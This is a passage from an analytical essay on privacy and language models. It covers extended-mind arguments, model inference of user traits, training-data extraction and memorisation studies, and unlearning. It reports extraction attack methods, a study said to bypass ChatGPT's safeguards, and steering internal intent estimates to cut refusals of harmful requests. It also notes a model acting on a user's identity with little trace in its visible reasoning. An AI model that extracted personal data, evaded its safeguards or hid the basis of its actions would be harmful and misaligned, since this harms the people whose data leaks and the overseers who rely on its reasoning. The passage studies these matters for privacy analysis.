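Another reply, given in *Taking Diaries and Analyzing Every Word* (Sattlecker, 2022), is that the agency and its software gain access together, so it is a mistake to look only at the program. The idea comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In 1998 they described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook and writes down whatever he needs to remember. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so the directions in it are among his beliefs even while it is shut.

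Sattlecker imagines that Otto has a digital notebook that searches the personal files on a woman's computer and writes notes about her for him. When Otto reads a note, he gains access to her information. Sattlecker argues that he also has access to the notes he hasn't read, because they play the same role as facts he has memorised. In the same way, when the NSA's software analyses messages, it does a job that an analyst would otherwise do, so the agency has access even if no employee looks.

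The claim about Otto is hard to accept. If someone asked him whether the woman was ill, he would open the notebook and be surprised by the answer, and people are not usually surprised by their own beliefs. Clark and Chalmers noted that Otto had consciously endorsed what was in his original notebook, though they weren't sure belief requires this. Otto has never endorsed the unread notes about the woman.

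The claim is more convincing for organisations. Suppose the agency's software reads a man's messages and puts him on a no-fly list with no employee involved. We would naturally say that the agency knew what he had written, because it acted on the messages through its ordinary procedures. Sattlecker considers the objection that an agency, unlike Otto, is only a crowd of people with different aims, and answers that a shared goal can unify such a system.

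However, the theory surprisingly puts Mira herself in Otto's position, because the notes in her assistant's memory are there to help her. If the notes are part of anyone's extended mind, they are part of hers, unless the provider also uses them for its own purposes, such as choosing advertisements. Her log gives no better reason to think the provider has access, since the provider merely stores it. Sattlecker suspects that copying and storing data may also count as access, but bases the argument on the analysis of data.

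Chopra and White, in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, reach a similar conclusion through law. The law often attributes what an employee learns at work to the employer, and they propose treating software agents the same way. They consider it irrelevant that only an artificial agent had access to someone's email, and look instead at the agent's capabilities. This is a sensible way to decide who should answer for a breach. But attributed knowledge doesn't establish that anyone has learned anything, because the law can also treat a firm as knowing the contents of a letter that has sat unopened in its post room.

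### Whether language models understand

When Müller finished his paper in 2007, he could say that almost everyone agreed computers didn't understand anything. The computers Posner described searched for names and phone numbers, but a current language model can read a year of a woman's emails, summarise her quarrel with her sister and answer questions about why it started.

Sceptics think this makes no difference. John Searle (1980) imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. However good the answers are, the man doesn't understand them, and Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. If he is right, improving a model only improves the rules it follows. Daniel Dennett held instead that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is a good way to explain and predict what it does.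 By that standard, an assistant that suggests a flat walking route because its notes mention Mira's illness understands the note well enough.

The argument about privacy requires "understand" to mean the same thing in both premises, but it doesn't require settling this debate. In Dennett's sense, the first premise is plausible, but the second is false of current models. Searle's sense may well make the second premise true, but it makes the first harder to believe. Suppose a man installs a program that reads his wife's messages, works out that she is planning to leave him and cancels her train ticket, all without telling him. It would not comfort her much to learn that the program didn't really understand her messages.

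An access theorist could reply that the husband has done something terrible to her but has not diminished her informational privacy. This is only a stipulation unless the theorist can explain why privacy should depend on the sort of understanding Searle had in mind. One possible explanation is embarrassment. People mind being known by someone who can form an opinion of them, and many who would never undress in front of a stranger do so in front of a cat. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, asks which quality in people makes others feel shy around them, and warns against assuming that it is intelligence. But people also want privacy because information about them can be used against them, and a program can use it that way whether or not it has opinions.

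So the argument can no longer rely on machines being too crude to grasp what they process. An access theorist has to say that only a conscious reader, or one with understanding in Searle's sense, can diminish privacy, and so accept that the program reading the wife's messages doesn't diminish hers.

Even if machines can gain access to personal data, they don't necessarily do so just by holding it. An assistant would gain access to Mira's notes when it processed them, not while they sat in storage between conversations. In the version where her data is in the model's weights, the access would have happened during training, and any complaint about it would be just as strong if the finished model had retained nothing about her.

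### What models estimate about their users

A model may also infer facts that Mira never gave it. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights each, using about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. For each conversation or prompt, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including gender, income, mood and intent, and recorded the probability it gave each answer.

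They then looked for these estimates inside the model. They compressed its internal state at the end of a conversation to 128 numbers and inserted them into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They adjusted only the compression and the insertion until the second copy answered the questions about the user much as the first had. The 128 numbers kept almost all the information about the user that a simple classifier could find in the full internal state.

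In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing these numbers towards a different answer, such as "female" instead of "male", switched the model's answer 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random push of the same size. When Holmov and colleagues shifted the estimate of the user's intent from hostile towards harmless, the model refused 62% of the same harmful requests, down from 98%.

The evidence is strongest for intent. On 390 prompts, a classifier using only the model's internal estimate of intent predicted with 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse, and nobody had to ask the model about the user first. For attributes such as income, the experiment shows that the model can produce an estimate when asked and that the estimate can affect its answers, but not that the model estimates every user's income unprompted. The interventions were also imprecise, since intervening on one attribute changed the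 answers about the others 37% of the time.

Some earlier evidence that models form a picture of their users is weaker than it looked. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal state of Llama-2-Chat-13B that identified users' age, gender, education and social class with 94% to 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the test with classifiers that used no language model and saw only the words and letters of the conversations. They did about as well, scoring 98% for age, the same as Chen's, and 92% for gender, compared with Chen's 94%. The role-played users' wording was enough to reveal these traits, so the high scores don't establish that the model had formed a picture of them, though it may have.

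The estimates are also not especially accurate. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), a leading model, Kimi K2.6, tried to identify users' demographics from their conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of the attributes tested, gender and English proficiency. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that models rely on stereotypes about the topics people raise, and that for some groups the stereotype persisted even after users said they belonged to a different group. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), Engelmann and Nissenbaum warn against assuming that AI can infer "everything from everything".

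In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation, the most extreme case in the study. A provider could run a similar model over Mira's log to try to learn more about her than she had typed.

Accuracy matters to the access account because nobody gains access to a fact by getting it wrong. A model that mistakes Mira for a healthy man has learned nothing about her, though some philosophers would ask whether a belief can wrong the person it is about. If the model correctly guesses a diagnosis she never mentioned, it comes closer to gaining access.

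### Use without disclosure

An assistant can act on information it holds about someone without mentioning it. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used an email address and a short memory file to tell Claude which of 280 people it was working for, then gave it tasks unrelated to the user's identity. When the user was a well-known figure in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would carry out a choice it had just made. For Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, the drop was 5 points. Yet Claude's visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials. These effects are small, and the researchers supplied the identities instead of leaving Claude to infer them, but they show that such use can leave little trace.

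*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example with much higher stakes. X confides in a chatbot about having terminal cancer and later applies for life insurance. The insurer's AI system has direct or indirect access to the chatbot's model or memory. It rates X as likely to die early and recommends refusing cover, whereas it might have recommended approval if X had never mentioned the cancer. If the insurer follows the recommendation automatically, X loses the insurance because of a private remark, even though no human has read the conversation and the system has not repeated any of it. KC and colleagues conclude that disclosure can't be the only point at which privacy harm begins.

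The example has two weaknesses. If the chatbot company gives the insurer's system access to the chatbot's memory, it has disclosed X's data, even if only a machine receives it. Insurers also normally ask about serious illness, and an applicant who conceals terminal cancer is not a very sympathetic victim.

Another version from KC and colleagues addresses the second weakness. In it, X is a cancer survivor who can legally keep a past diagnosis from insurers. The chatbot remembers X's fear that the cancer will return, and helps fill in the insurer's questionnaire. Its draft never mentions cancer but does mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates X as a higher risk. However, X submitted those answers, so X did disclose something.

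A combination of the two works better. Suppose the company that runs the chatbot also sells the insurance, and its software charges X, the cancer survivor, more because of what X once typed. No data has left the company and no employee has seen it, but the company has still used a fact against X that X had every right to keep out of the decision. If disclosure were the test, X would have no complaint, and that seems clearly wrong.

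An access theorist can agree that the company wronged X, and could call the wrong unfair treatment instead of a loss of privacy, much as Macnish does with mass surveillance. This is consistent, but it means that a theory of privacy doesn't cover a company's exploitation of someone's medical history. Alternatively, the theorist can say that the company gained access, because it acted on the information just as if an underwriter had read it. That seems the better description, but it means dropping the requirement that a person understand the information. On either description, X's complaint depends on what the company did. If its software had ignored the remark about cancer, X would have paid the normal price and been in the same position as Mira.

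Using personal data can also disclose it without anyone intending to. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes UMPeek, a method that uses a personalised agent's choices to infer what it has retained about its user, without access to its records. Follow-up questions help rule out other explanations for those choices. An agent that relies less on what it remembers gives less away, but can also be less useful. A friend who borrowed Mira's phone and noticed that the assistant kept avoiding hills might infer her illness without any special method, and then a person would know about it.

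## What the weights retain: the evidence from extraction

The weights version of Mira's case assumes that the right prompt would retrieve her phone number from the model. Mira is invented, but researchers have tried to extract thousands of real email addresses and phone numbers from language models. The models did not produce most of these, but they did produce some, including a few that appeared only once in the training data.

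### How training leaves a string behind

Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that comes next. As Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), a model would score best if it memorised what follows every passage in its training data. Models mostly improve more efficiently, by learning patterns that help with many passages. Such patterns let a model predict that a phone number probably follows "call me on", but not which number. To predict those digits well, the model has to retain something about them.

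Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model can memorise particular passages word for word even when its average error shows little sign of memorisation. Before 2020, many researchers assumed that large models hardly ever memorised their training data. A model that had done so should predict that data much better than new text, and the average error of OpenAI's GPT-2 was only about 10% lower on its training data. But that figure is an average over millions of documents, so memorising particular passages would barely change it.

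Repetition makes this more likely, because training adjusts the weights to make a string slightly more probable each time it appears. Carlini and colleagues found a web page in GPT-2's training data that repeated certain Reddit links. Of the links they report, the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every one that appeared at least 33 times on the page and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version, with less than a tenth as many weights, reproduced none of them from the same prompt. A larger model has more capacity for details that help predict only one passage.

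Mira wrote her number only once, so the model is less likely to have memorized it. If she had put it in a signature that the forum attached to all her posts, it might have appeared in the training data hundreds of times.

### Measuring memorisation

Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if some prompt makes the model give it as the likeliest continuation. A string is *k-eidetic memorised* if it is extractable and appears in at most *k* of the training documents. A city's postcode might appear in thousands of documents, and nobody minds if a model memorises it. Mira's number would have a *k* of 1. The definition counts documents, so a page that repeats a number fifty times counts once. It has a loophole, because a model will repeat almost any number if someone includes it in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by using only short prompts.

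This definition gives a yes-or-no answer, which can mislead. The usual test gives the model the text that came before the string and takes the likeliest token at every step. But chatbots usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model ranked one token of the correct passage second. The usual test took the first-ranked token, so the output diverged from the passage and the test recorded a failure. With random sampling, the model produced all 50 tokens of the passage 16.2% of the time, so a user would need about six tries on average.

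Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability that a model produces a string at least once in *n* independent tries with the same prompt. If the model produces the string with probability *p* on each try, the chance that it never appears is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This can be calculated without running all *n* queries, because *p* is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token in the string. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to a newer type of language model.

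The two tests can give very different results. Hayes and colleagues tried both on 10,000 passages from the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, reproduced 1.3% of the passages on the usual test but could reproduce 9.04% given enough tries. For a model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and about 16%.

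### A one-in-a-million phone number

Suppose Mira's number has ten digits and that, for simplicity, all ten are equally hard to guess. A random guess would be right with a probability of 10^-10. Suppose also that when a prompt contains her name and the opening of her post, the model continues with her number with a probability of 10^-6, which is 10,000 times higher than chance. A small increase in the probability of each digit is enough to produce this. If the model gave each correct digit a probability of about 25% instead of 10%, the ten probabilities would multiply to roughly 10^-6.

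A thousand queries would reveal Mira's number about 0.1% of the time, and a million queries about 63% of the time. If the model guessed at random, a million queries would reveal it only 0.01% of the time. A popular chatbot answers far more than a million queries, but hardly any of them would begin with her name and the opening of her post.

So when a developer says that a model "never reveals" Mira's number, this can usually mean only that the number is unlikely to appear in the queries people will actually make. The probability also depends on the prompt and on how the system chooses its tokens. Some systems discard all but the most likely tokens at each step. If part of her number is among the discarded tokens, repeating that prompt will never produce it, and the developer's claim is literally true for that prompt. Someone running the same weights with a different sampling setting might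 still get it.

Someone who did get her number wouldn't necessarily know it. It would appear about once in a million answers, with nothing to distinguish it from a great many wrong numbers, some of which might appear more often. Hayes and colleagues note that people can often check a phone number or credit card number by other means, which makes a short list of candidates dangerous. A list of a million is much less useful.

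### From planted secrets to ChatGPT

Hayes and colleagues trace their approach partly to work from 2019, in which Nicholas Carlini and others planted unique strings, called canaries, in a model's training data. Carlini's team then calculated how many guesses an attacker would need to find a canary, starting with the strings to which the model assigned the highest probability. This showed that models could memorise training data, but the canaries were artificial secrets.

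In 2020 Carlini and colleagues looked for real training data that GPT-2 had memorised. They had the model generate 600,000 samples, picked out 1,800 that seemed likely to be memorised, and checked these against the web and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. They confirmed that 604 were memorised. Most were harmless, such as news headlines and software licences, but 16 contained the contact details of private individuals. GPT-2 also reproduced long random identifiers, including one that appeared in a single training document. Because these identifiers are random, the model could not have produced them from general patterns.

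*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported that the GPT-2 attack had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of the training data. However, it also found that such attacks had been far more successful than earlier work indicated. Earlier researchers had lacked the training data needed to confirm their results, so the 2023 study started with models whose training data was public. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, credit the 2023 study with recovering gigabytes of training text and bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards.

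Al Sahili and colleagues also show that a model can reproduce text that appeared only once in its training data. They tested a model on 1,000 such passages. Given the first half of a passage, it reproduced the second half exactly about 50% of the time. The passages came from a benchmark made for an extraction contest, so this is not the rate for ordinary text, and certainly not for a typical forum post.

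### Real addresses and phone numbers in 2026

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful numbers for Mira's case. The researchers tested seven open models whose training data included the Enron emails, and listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that were certainly in that data. In each of 63 runs, they gave one model 5,000 prompts, for 315,000 outputs in all. They counted an address or number as leaked only if it was on the list.

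The largest model, GPT-J, has 6 billion weights. Given blank email templates with no text from any real email, it produced an average of 374 different real addresses per run. Prompts taken from real training emails produced only slightly more, 413. In the Pythia family, whose models share the same training data and design, a model about nine times larger produced about 40 times more real addresses.

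Across all the runs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 1,843 addresses and 1,091 phone numbers. The table groups them by how often each appeared in the training data.

| Appearances in training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
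| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14 to just under 50 | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| About 50 or more | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

The closest figure to a base rate for Mira is the 8 in 564 for phone numbers that appeared once, but it is a rough guide at best. It combines seven models, and the prompts weren't aimed at anyone in particular, so a determined search for one person might do better. But Makhlouf and colleagues counted a phone number as leaked even if the model didn't connect it with its owner, and a number without a name would tell a stranger very little about Mira.

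Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, gave models the text that came just before each of 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). A Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of these items exactly, and one with 160 million weights reproduced 2.7%. The larger model reproduced almost 20% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers, and for phone numbers there was no clear trend with model size. Models were about five times more likely to reproduce the area code than the full number.

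A longer prompt may extract more personal data. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-J with up to 200 tokens of the original text, whereas Subramani and colleagues had used at most 80. GPT-J produced 726 of 4,695 email addresses and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers, or about 16% of each. The two studies also used different models and test items, so prompt length may not fully explain the difference in results.

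Anyone who can type out the 200 tokens before Mira's number, as these tests require, probably has her post in front of them, including the number. They would learn something new from the model only if the number had since disappeared from the page. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had memorised some text that was no longer on the web pages it came from, and they warned that models could become an unintentional archive of removed material. If Mira deleted her post, the model might be one of the few places where her number survived.

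### Extraction through a commercial interface

Most people can use the strongest models only through a company's text interface. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, propose a way to measure the risk of extraction in that setting, though they tested open models and not live services. They express the number of queries an attacker should expect to need as a power of two, as cryptographers do when rating the strength of a code. If each query had a 10^-6 probability of returning Mira's number, an attacker should expect to need about 2^20 queries, compared with about 2^33 for blind guessing.

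Their attacker is unrealistically capable because he already has the complete text and always uses the best settings for extracting it. The results are therefore closer to an upper bound than a prediction of what a real attacker would achieve. Still, for many ten-token strings of web text, access to the model Llama 3.1 8B reduced the expected number of guesses from roughly a thousand to about one.

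Liu and colleagues also point out that with unlimited tries a model may eventually produce any text. If a model held every string that some number of queries would produce, it would hold everyone's phone number, including numbers that were never in its training data. The possession-based view therefore needs a stricter test. Such a test could measure how much training on a text raised its probability, or how probable the text is now, for whatever reason, and Liu and colleagues distinguish the two. A model may recite a famous speech perfectly, but removing one copy of the speech from the training data would hardly have changed that. By contrast, training raised the probability of Mira's number 10,000-fold, but only to one in a million.

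The increase is evidence that her post left a trace in the weights. But the possession-based view is about data in a form that others could read, so the present probability matters more. The developer plainly has her number in readable form at 50% and plainly doesn't at 10^-10. Between those probabilities, having the number is a matter of degree, so anyone who thinks that holding it is enough to wrong her has to choose a threshold or accept that the wrong comes in degrees too.

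### Memory or good guessing?

A model can also produce a real person's details without having memorised them. If a prompt gives a man's full name and the start of his email address, the rest of the address may be easy to guess. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies counted many such guesses as leaks.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. For each email address or phone number, they gave the model the 100 tokens that came before it in the training data and measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 527 of the email addresses (1.08%) and 118 of the phone numbers (0.23%). On average, the successful prompts already contained a string matching 90% of the email address or 85% of the phone number. When the researchers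 kept only the prompts that contained less than half of the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. Many of the completed phone numbers came from prompts containing a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed in the last digit or two.

Other tests gave similar results. When the prompt gave a person's name and asked for an email address, the largest model was right 0.06% of the time, mostly with Gmail addresses that followed directly from the name. Luo and colleagues also tried eight methods for detecting whether a passage had been in the training data, and these did little better than chance. When they asked for lists of email addresses and phone numbers without giving any hints, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers in 640,000 outputs of each kind. They consider this negligible, and many of the outputs were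 generic addresses beginning with "info" or "service", but 2,074 is a lot of real phone numbers even if some were produced by chance.

Luo and colleagues have a good case about email addresses. Makhlouf and colleagues concede that a model might have produced some of their Enron addresses by joining a common first name to a common surname, and their blank templates don't rule this out. If Mira's address is her full name at Gmail, a model that was never trained on her post could produce it, and so could anyone who knows her name. Even for phone numbers, getting the area code right improves the odds of guessing the whole number a thousandfold, so part of the 10,000-fold increase in Mira's case could come from the model associating her with her city.

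But guessing can't explain GPT-2's random identifiers, and it can't easily explain why Makhlouf and colleagues recovered addresses that appeared 50 times or more at about 160 times the rate of those that appeared once. Hayes and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by running their test on 10,000 emails that the model had never seen. Of these, 0.3% were at least 90% likely to come out within 500,000 queries, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. The unseen emails came from a spam collection, so the two sets weren't perfectly matched, but the gap is large.

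The test that Luo and colleagues use may also be too strict. A model could have memorised an address that resembles the words before it, and the test would discard that case along with the guesses. The test is a sensible standard for proving memorisation, but failing it doesn't prove that a model has forgotten. The failure of their eight methods for recognising training passages doesn't prove this either. Those methods look for signs that training changed the model's response to a passage, and Liu and colleagues show that such signs can be weak even when the passage is easy to extract.

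### Failed searches and convincing inventions

Mira's number may still be in the model even if someone tries to get it out and fails. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening digits of pi, it continued correctly for 25 digits. When they put the words "pi is" in front, it got 799 digits right. The weights were the same both times, so a tester who tried only the first prompt would have badly underestimated what they retained.

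Nazare and colleagues found the same sensitivity with personal information. When they reworded their English prompts, the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles as before. Translating the prompts closely into another language often reduced the count less. Llama 3.2 3B, a multilingual model, produced 329 email addresses from the English prompts and 195 from the French ones, although a web search for a sample of the translations found no copies that the model might have learned from. GPT-J, a mainly English model, went from 726 addresses to 121. So a developer who tests a model in one language with one set of prompts can't conclude that a piece of personal data is absent.

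A convincing answer isn't necessarily a leak. In one experiment by Makhlouf and colleagues, the model GPT-Neo 1.3B produced on average 1,632 different strings per run that looked like email addresses, but only 27 were on the list of real Enron addresses. For phone numbers, 15 out of 939 were on the list. Because the list covered only the Enron emails, a few of the others may have belonged to real people outside Enron, but someone reading the output couldn't have told which were real. So if a chatbot gives a phone number for Mira, that alone doesn't show that it retained hers. Even a correct number might have come from a web search or from her own earlier messages.

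The models in these experiments are also small and mostly old. Researchers keep using them because their training data is public, and without that data it is very hard to establish whether a model memorised a string. The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their training data, so outsiders know least about memorisation in the models that most people use.

### Is a model a database?

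Stout (2026) argues in *LLMs Are Not Databases* that a model is not a store of personal records. The paper comes from the International Center for Law & Economics, a policy institute, and openly opposes privacy rules built on the database analogy. According to Stout, a model's weights encode probabilities over sequences of tokens and contain no entries to look up. Word-for-word memorisation is rare, at about 1% to 4% in recent tests of leading models, and mostly affects text that appears many times. Stout concludes that privacy risk arises mainly when a model produces an output or someone uses it, rather than from what the model contains.

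Much of this is right. A language model cannot reliably list what it holds or report that it holds nothing about Mira, as a database can, and a database in which 27 of 1,632 addresses were real would be useless. The table above also supports Stout's claim that a model is unlikely to reproduce something a private person posted once.

Some of Stout's evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Stout says that Carlini and colleagues confirmed 604 extractions in more than 600,000 outputs, "about a 0.1% rate". But they checked only 1,800 of those outputs, so nobody knows how many of the rest were memorised. A third of the outputs they checked were memorised, but they had picked those outputs for looking suspicious, so neither figure is the share of GPT-2's outputs that came from memory. Stout also says that random prompting produces little or no copying, but Carlini and colleagues found 191 memorised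 passages among samples that GPT-2 generated without a prompt. And Stout lists phone numbers among the "highly predictable" strings that models memorise most easily. But the digits of a phone number are hard to predict, and both Subramani and colleagues and Nazare and colleagues found that models reproduced phone numbers less often than email addresses in most of their tests.

In *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, the privacy engineer Damien Desfontaines writes that a trained model keeps a "high-fidelity copy" of some of its training data. If that data contains phone numbers, Desfontaines says, some of them will inevitably end up in the model. Desfontaines adds that attackers can usually get such data out, and that every privacy problem gets worse as models grow. The post accuses OpenAI of lying when it calls memorisation a rare failure of training.

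Stout and Desfontaines disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Stout addresses how often memorisation happens, and Desfontaines whether it happens at all. A model can memorise a tiny fraction of its training data and still retain thousands of phone numbers, because the training data is so large. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile, the public collection of text used to train several of these models, contains about 300,000 American and Canadian phone numbers. A model that retained just 1% of them would hold 3,000 phone numbers.

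Desfontaines overstates the effect of size. Larger models memorise more when the training data stays the same, but developers also change the data. Stout notes that newer models often copy less than older ones, partly because developers now remove more duplicates. The phrase "high-fidelity copy" fits a string that a model produces at the first attempt much better than one it produces once in a million attempts. Hayes and colleagues, who measured both kinds, say that models do not contain bit-for-bit copies of their training data, and use "memorised" for text that someone can induce a model to reproduce closely.

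The database analogy is therefore wrong about how a model stores data, but this doesn't settle whether a developer possesses the data. If the right prompt brought out Mira's number every time, it would hardly matter to her that the weights contained no entry under her name. Stout's conclusion that risk arises mainly at the output doesn't follow from the rarity of memorisation alone. It also needs the premise that holding data nobody sees does no harm, and the possession-based and access-based views disagree about that premise.

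Desfontaines adds that nobody can predict which data a model will memorise, and that measuring memorisation afterwards is also difficult. Going by the Enron figures, the model trained on Mira's post probably doesn't hold her number in any form a person could retrieve, but its developer can't be sure and so can't tell her either way.

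## Refusing, filtering and unlearning: suppression against removal

Suppose someone does get Mira's number out of the model, and she complains to the developer. The developer could train the model to refuse requests for people's phone numbers, or filter its answers. It could also try to change the weights so that they no longer contain the number, which researchers call unlearning. Or it might have trained the model from the start so that it never retained her number. Any of these could stop the model from revealing the number, but with refusals and filters the developer still holds everything it held before.

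### Refusals and filters

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of requests it should decline. This training adjusts the weights only to change when the model answers, and isn't designed to remove the answer itself. A filter is a separate program that checks each answer and blocks any that contain, say, a phone number, leaving the weights unchanged. Desfontaines calls such measures "ad hoc" protections. They make leaks rarer in normal use but leave the data in the model.

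On the access-based view, a working filter gives Mira most of what she could want. But it protects her only from people who use the model through the developer's own service. The developer still has her data and can switch the filter off, and if it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

A filter can even add to the personal data a developer holds. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that a system may have to retain information to block it. A filter could block every phone number without storing any, but it would also block useful ones, such as the nearest pharmacy's. To block only Mira's number, it needs some record of that number. Storing a scrambled version would help little, because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a computer could scramble them all and look for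 the match. So to suppress a number that the weights produce once in a million tries, the developer would have to keep it in a far more readable form.

### What counts as unlearning

Bogen and colleagues wrote their paper because lawmakers and researchers had begun to treat unlearning as a way to carry out legal deletion requests. They separated two goals that the word had come to cover, removing the influence of training data from a model and suppressing unwanted outputs, and argued that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) also distinguish removal from suppression in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*. They complain that researchers still apply "unlearning" to refusals, filters and much else, and want to reserve the term for removal.

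Their definition compares the altered model with one that never had the data. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the part to forget (here, Mira's post) and *R* everything else. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the texts, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different weights. The comparison is therefore between two probability distributions over models:

- Exact unlearning: the altered model has the same distribution as a model trained from scratch on *R*.
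- Approximate unlearning: the distance between the two distributions, on some stated measure, is no more than a tolerance τ.

A developer can achieve exact unlearning by deleting Mira's post from the training data and training again, but for a large model this is usually far too expensive to do on request. A cheaper way is to divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine them, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of the models. Bogen and colleagues note that the developer has to plan for this before training. A developer cannot convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B to this design.

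Exact unlearning doesn't guarantee that the new model lacks the deleted facts. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) stresses that exact unlearning removes only what the model learned *because of* the deleted examples. If another patient quoted Mira's post in a reply that the developer missed, the retrained model could still learn her number. Bogen and colleagues add that a model might infer one person's health from what it learned about similar people.

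Triantafillou and colleagues therefore call this kind of removal "untraining", and use "unlearning" only for removing a whole subject, such as how to make a weapon. Mira is asking for untraining, the narrower of the two. It would cancel whatever her post added to the probability that the model outputs her number, and any remaining probability would come from other people's posts or from guessing.

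### How the methods work

Because full retraining costs so much, most methods alter the finished model. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted a passage. *Gradient ascent* adjusts them to increase the loss on the text to be forgotten, so each step makes the model less likely to produce Mira's digits.

The trouble is that a loss can grow without limit, so gradient ascent can go on damaging the model long after it has stopped producing the number. *Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on other text to hold the rest of the model in place. The program then minimises

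−L(forget) + α · L(retain),

where each L is a loss and α sets how much weight the other text gets. *Negative preference optimisation* compares the model with a frozen copy of its earlier self, and pushes less and less hard as the unwanted text becomes unlikely. According to *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), this avoids the collapse that gradient ascent can cause.

Other methods replace the answer. A developer can train the model on wrong phone numbers for Mira until the right one no longer stands out, or use an editing method that looks for the weights most responsible for a fact and overwrites the association. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data*, changed the name that the model GPT-J gave for the American president. The model then gave the new name when asked directly, but still gave the old one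 in response to a related prompt. Another method, *RMU*, scrambles the model's internal activity in some layers when a prompt touches on the forbidden subject and is meant to preserve it for everything else.

All of these methods shift numbers that also serve other purposes, so the developer has to test whether the information is gone afterwards.

### Testing whether the information is gone

Asking the altered model for the number doesn't reliably show whether the data has been removed. A model that refuses to answer passes this test perfectly, as Yoon and colleagues point out, while a model retrained without the data might still get an answer partly right.

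Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard. Information about a question is gone only if the weights would be the same, apart from chance variation, whatever the answer was. If *Y* is the answer and *U(θ)* the weights after unlearning, the mutual information *I(U(θ); Y)* must be zero, meaning that nobody could learn anything about the answer from the weights. Gradient ascent can fail this standard by making the correct answer too unlikely. If Mira's number ends in 7 and the model now rates 7 far below every other digit, someone could still infer her last digit from the weights.

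To test whether unlearning leaves information behind, Deeb and Roger used facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They applied three unlearning methods, gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, to the language model Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on 628 of the questions and tested it on 157 others. The retraining couldn't teach it those other answers, so if it started getting them right, it must have kept them through the unlearning.

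After retraining, models altered to unlearn facts from their main training reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger had also taught the model invented birthdays in a short extra round of training. For these, the figure was below 35% after unlearning by gradient difference or training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% on the same multiple-choice questions after the same retraining, so there may have been almost nothing left to recover.

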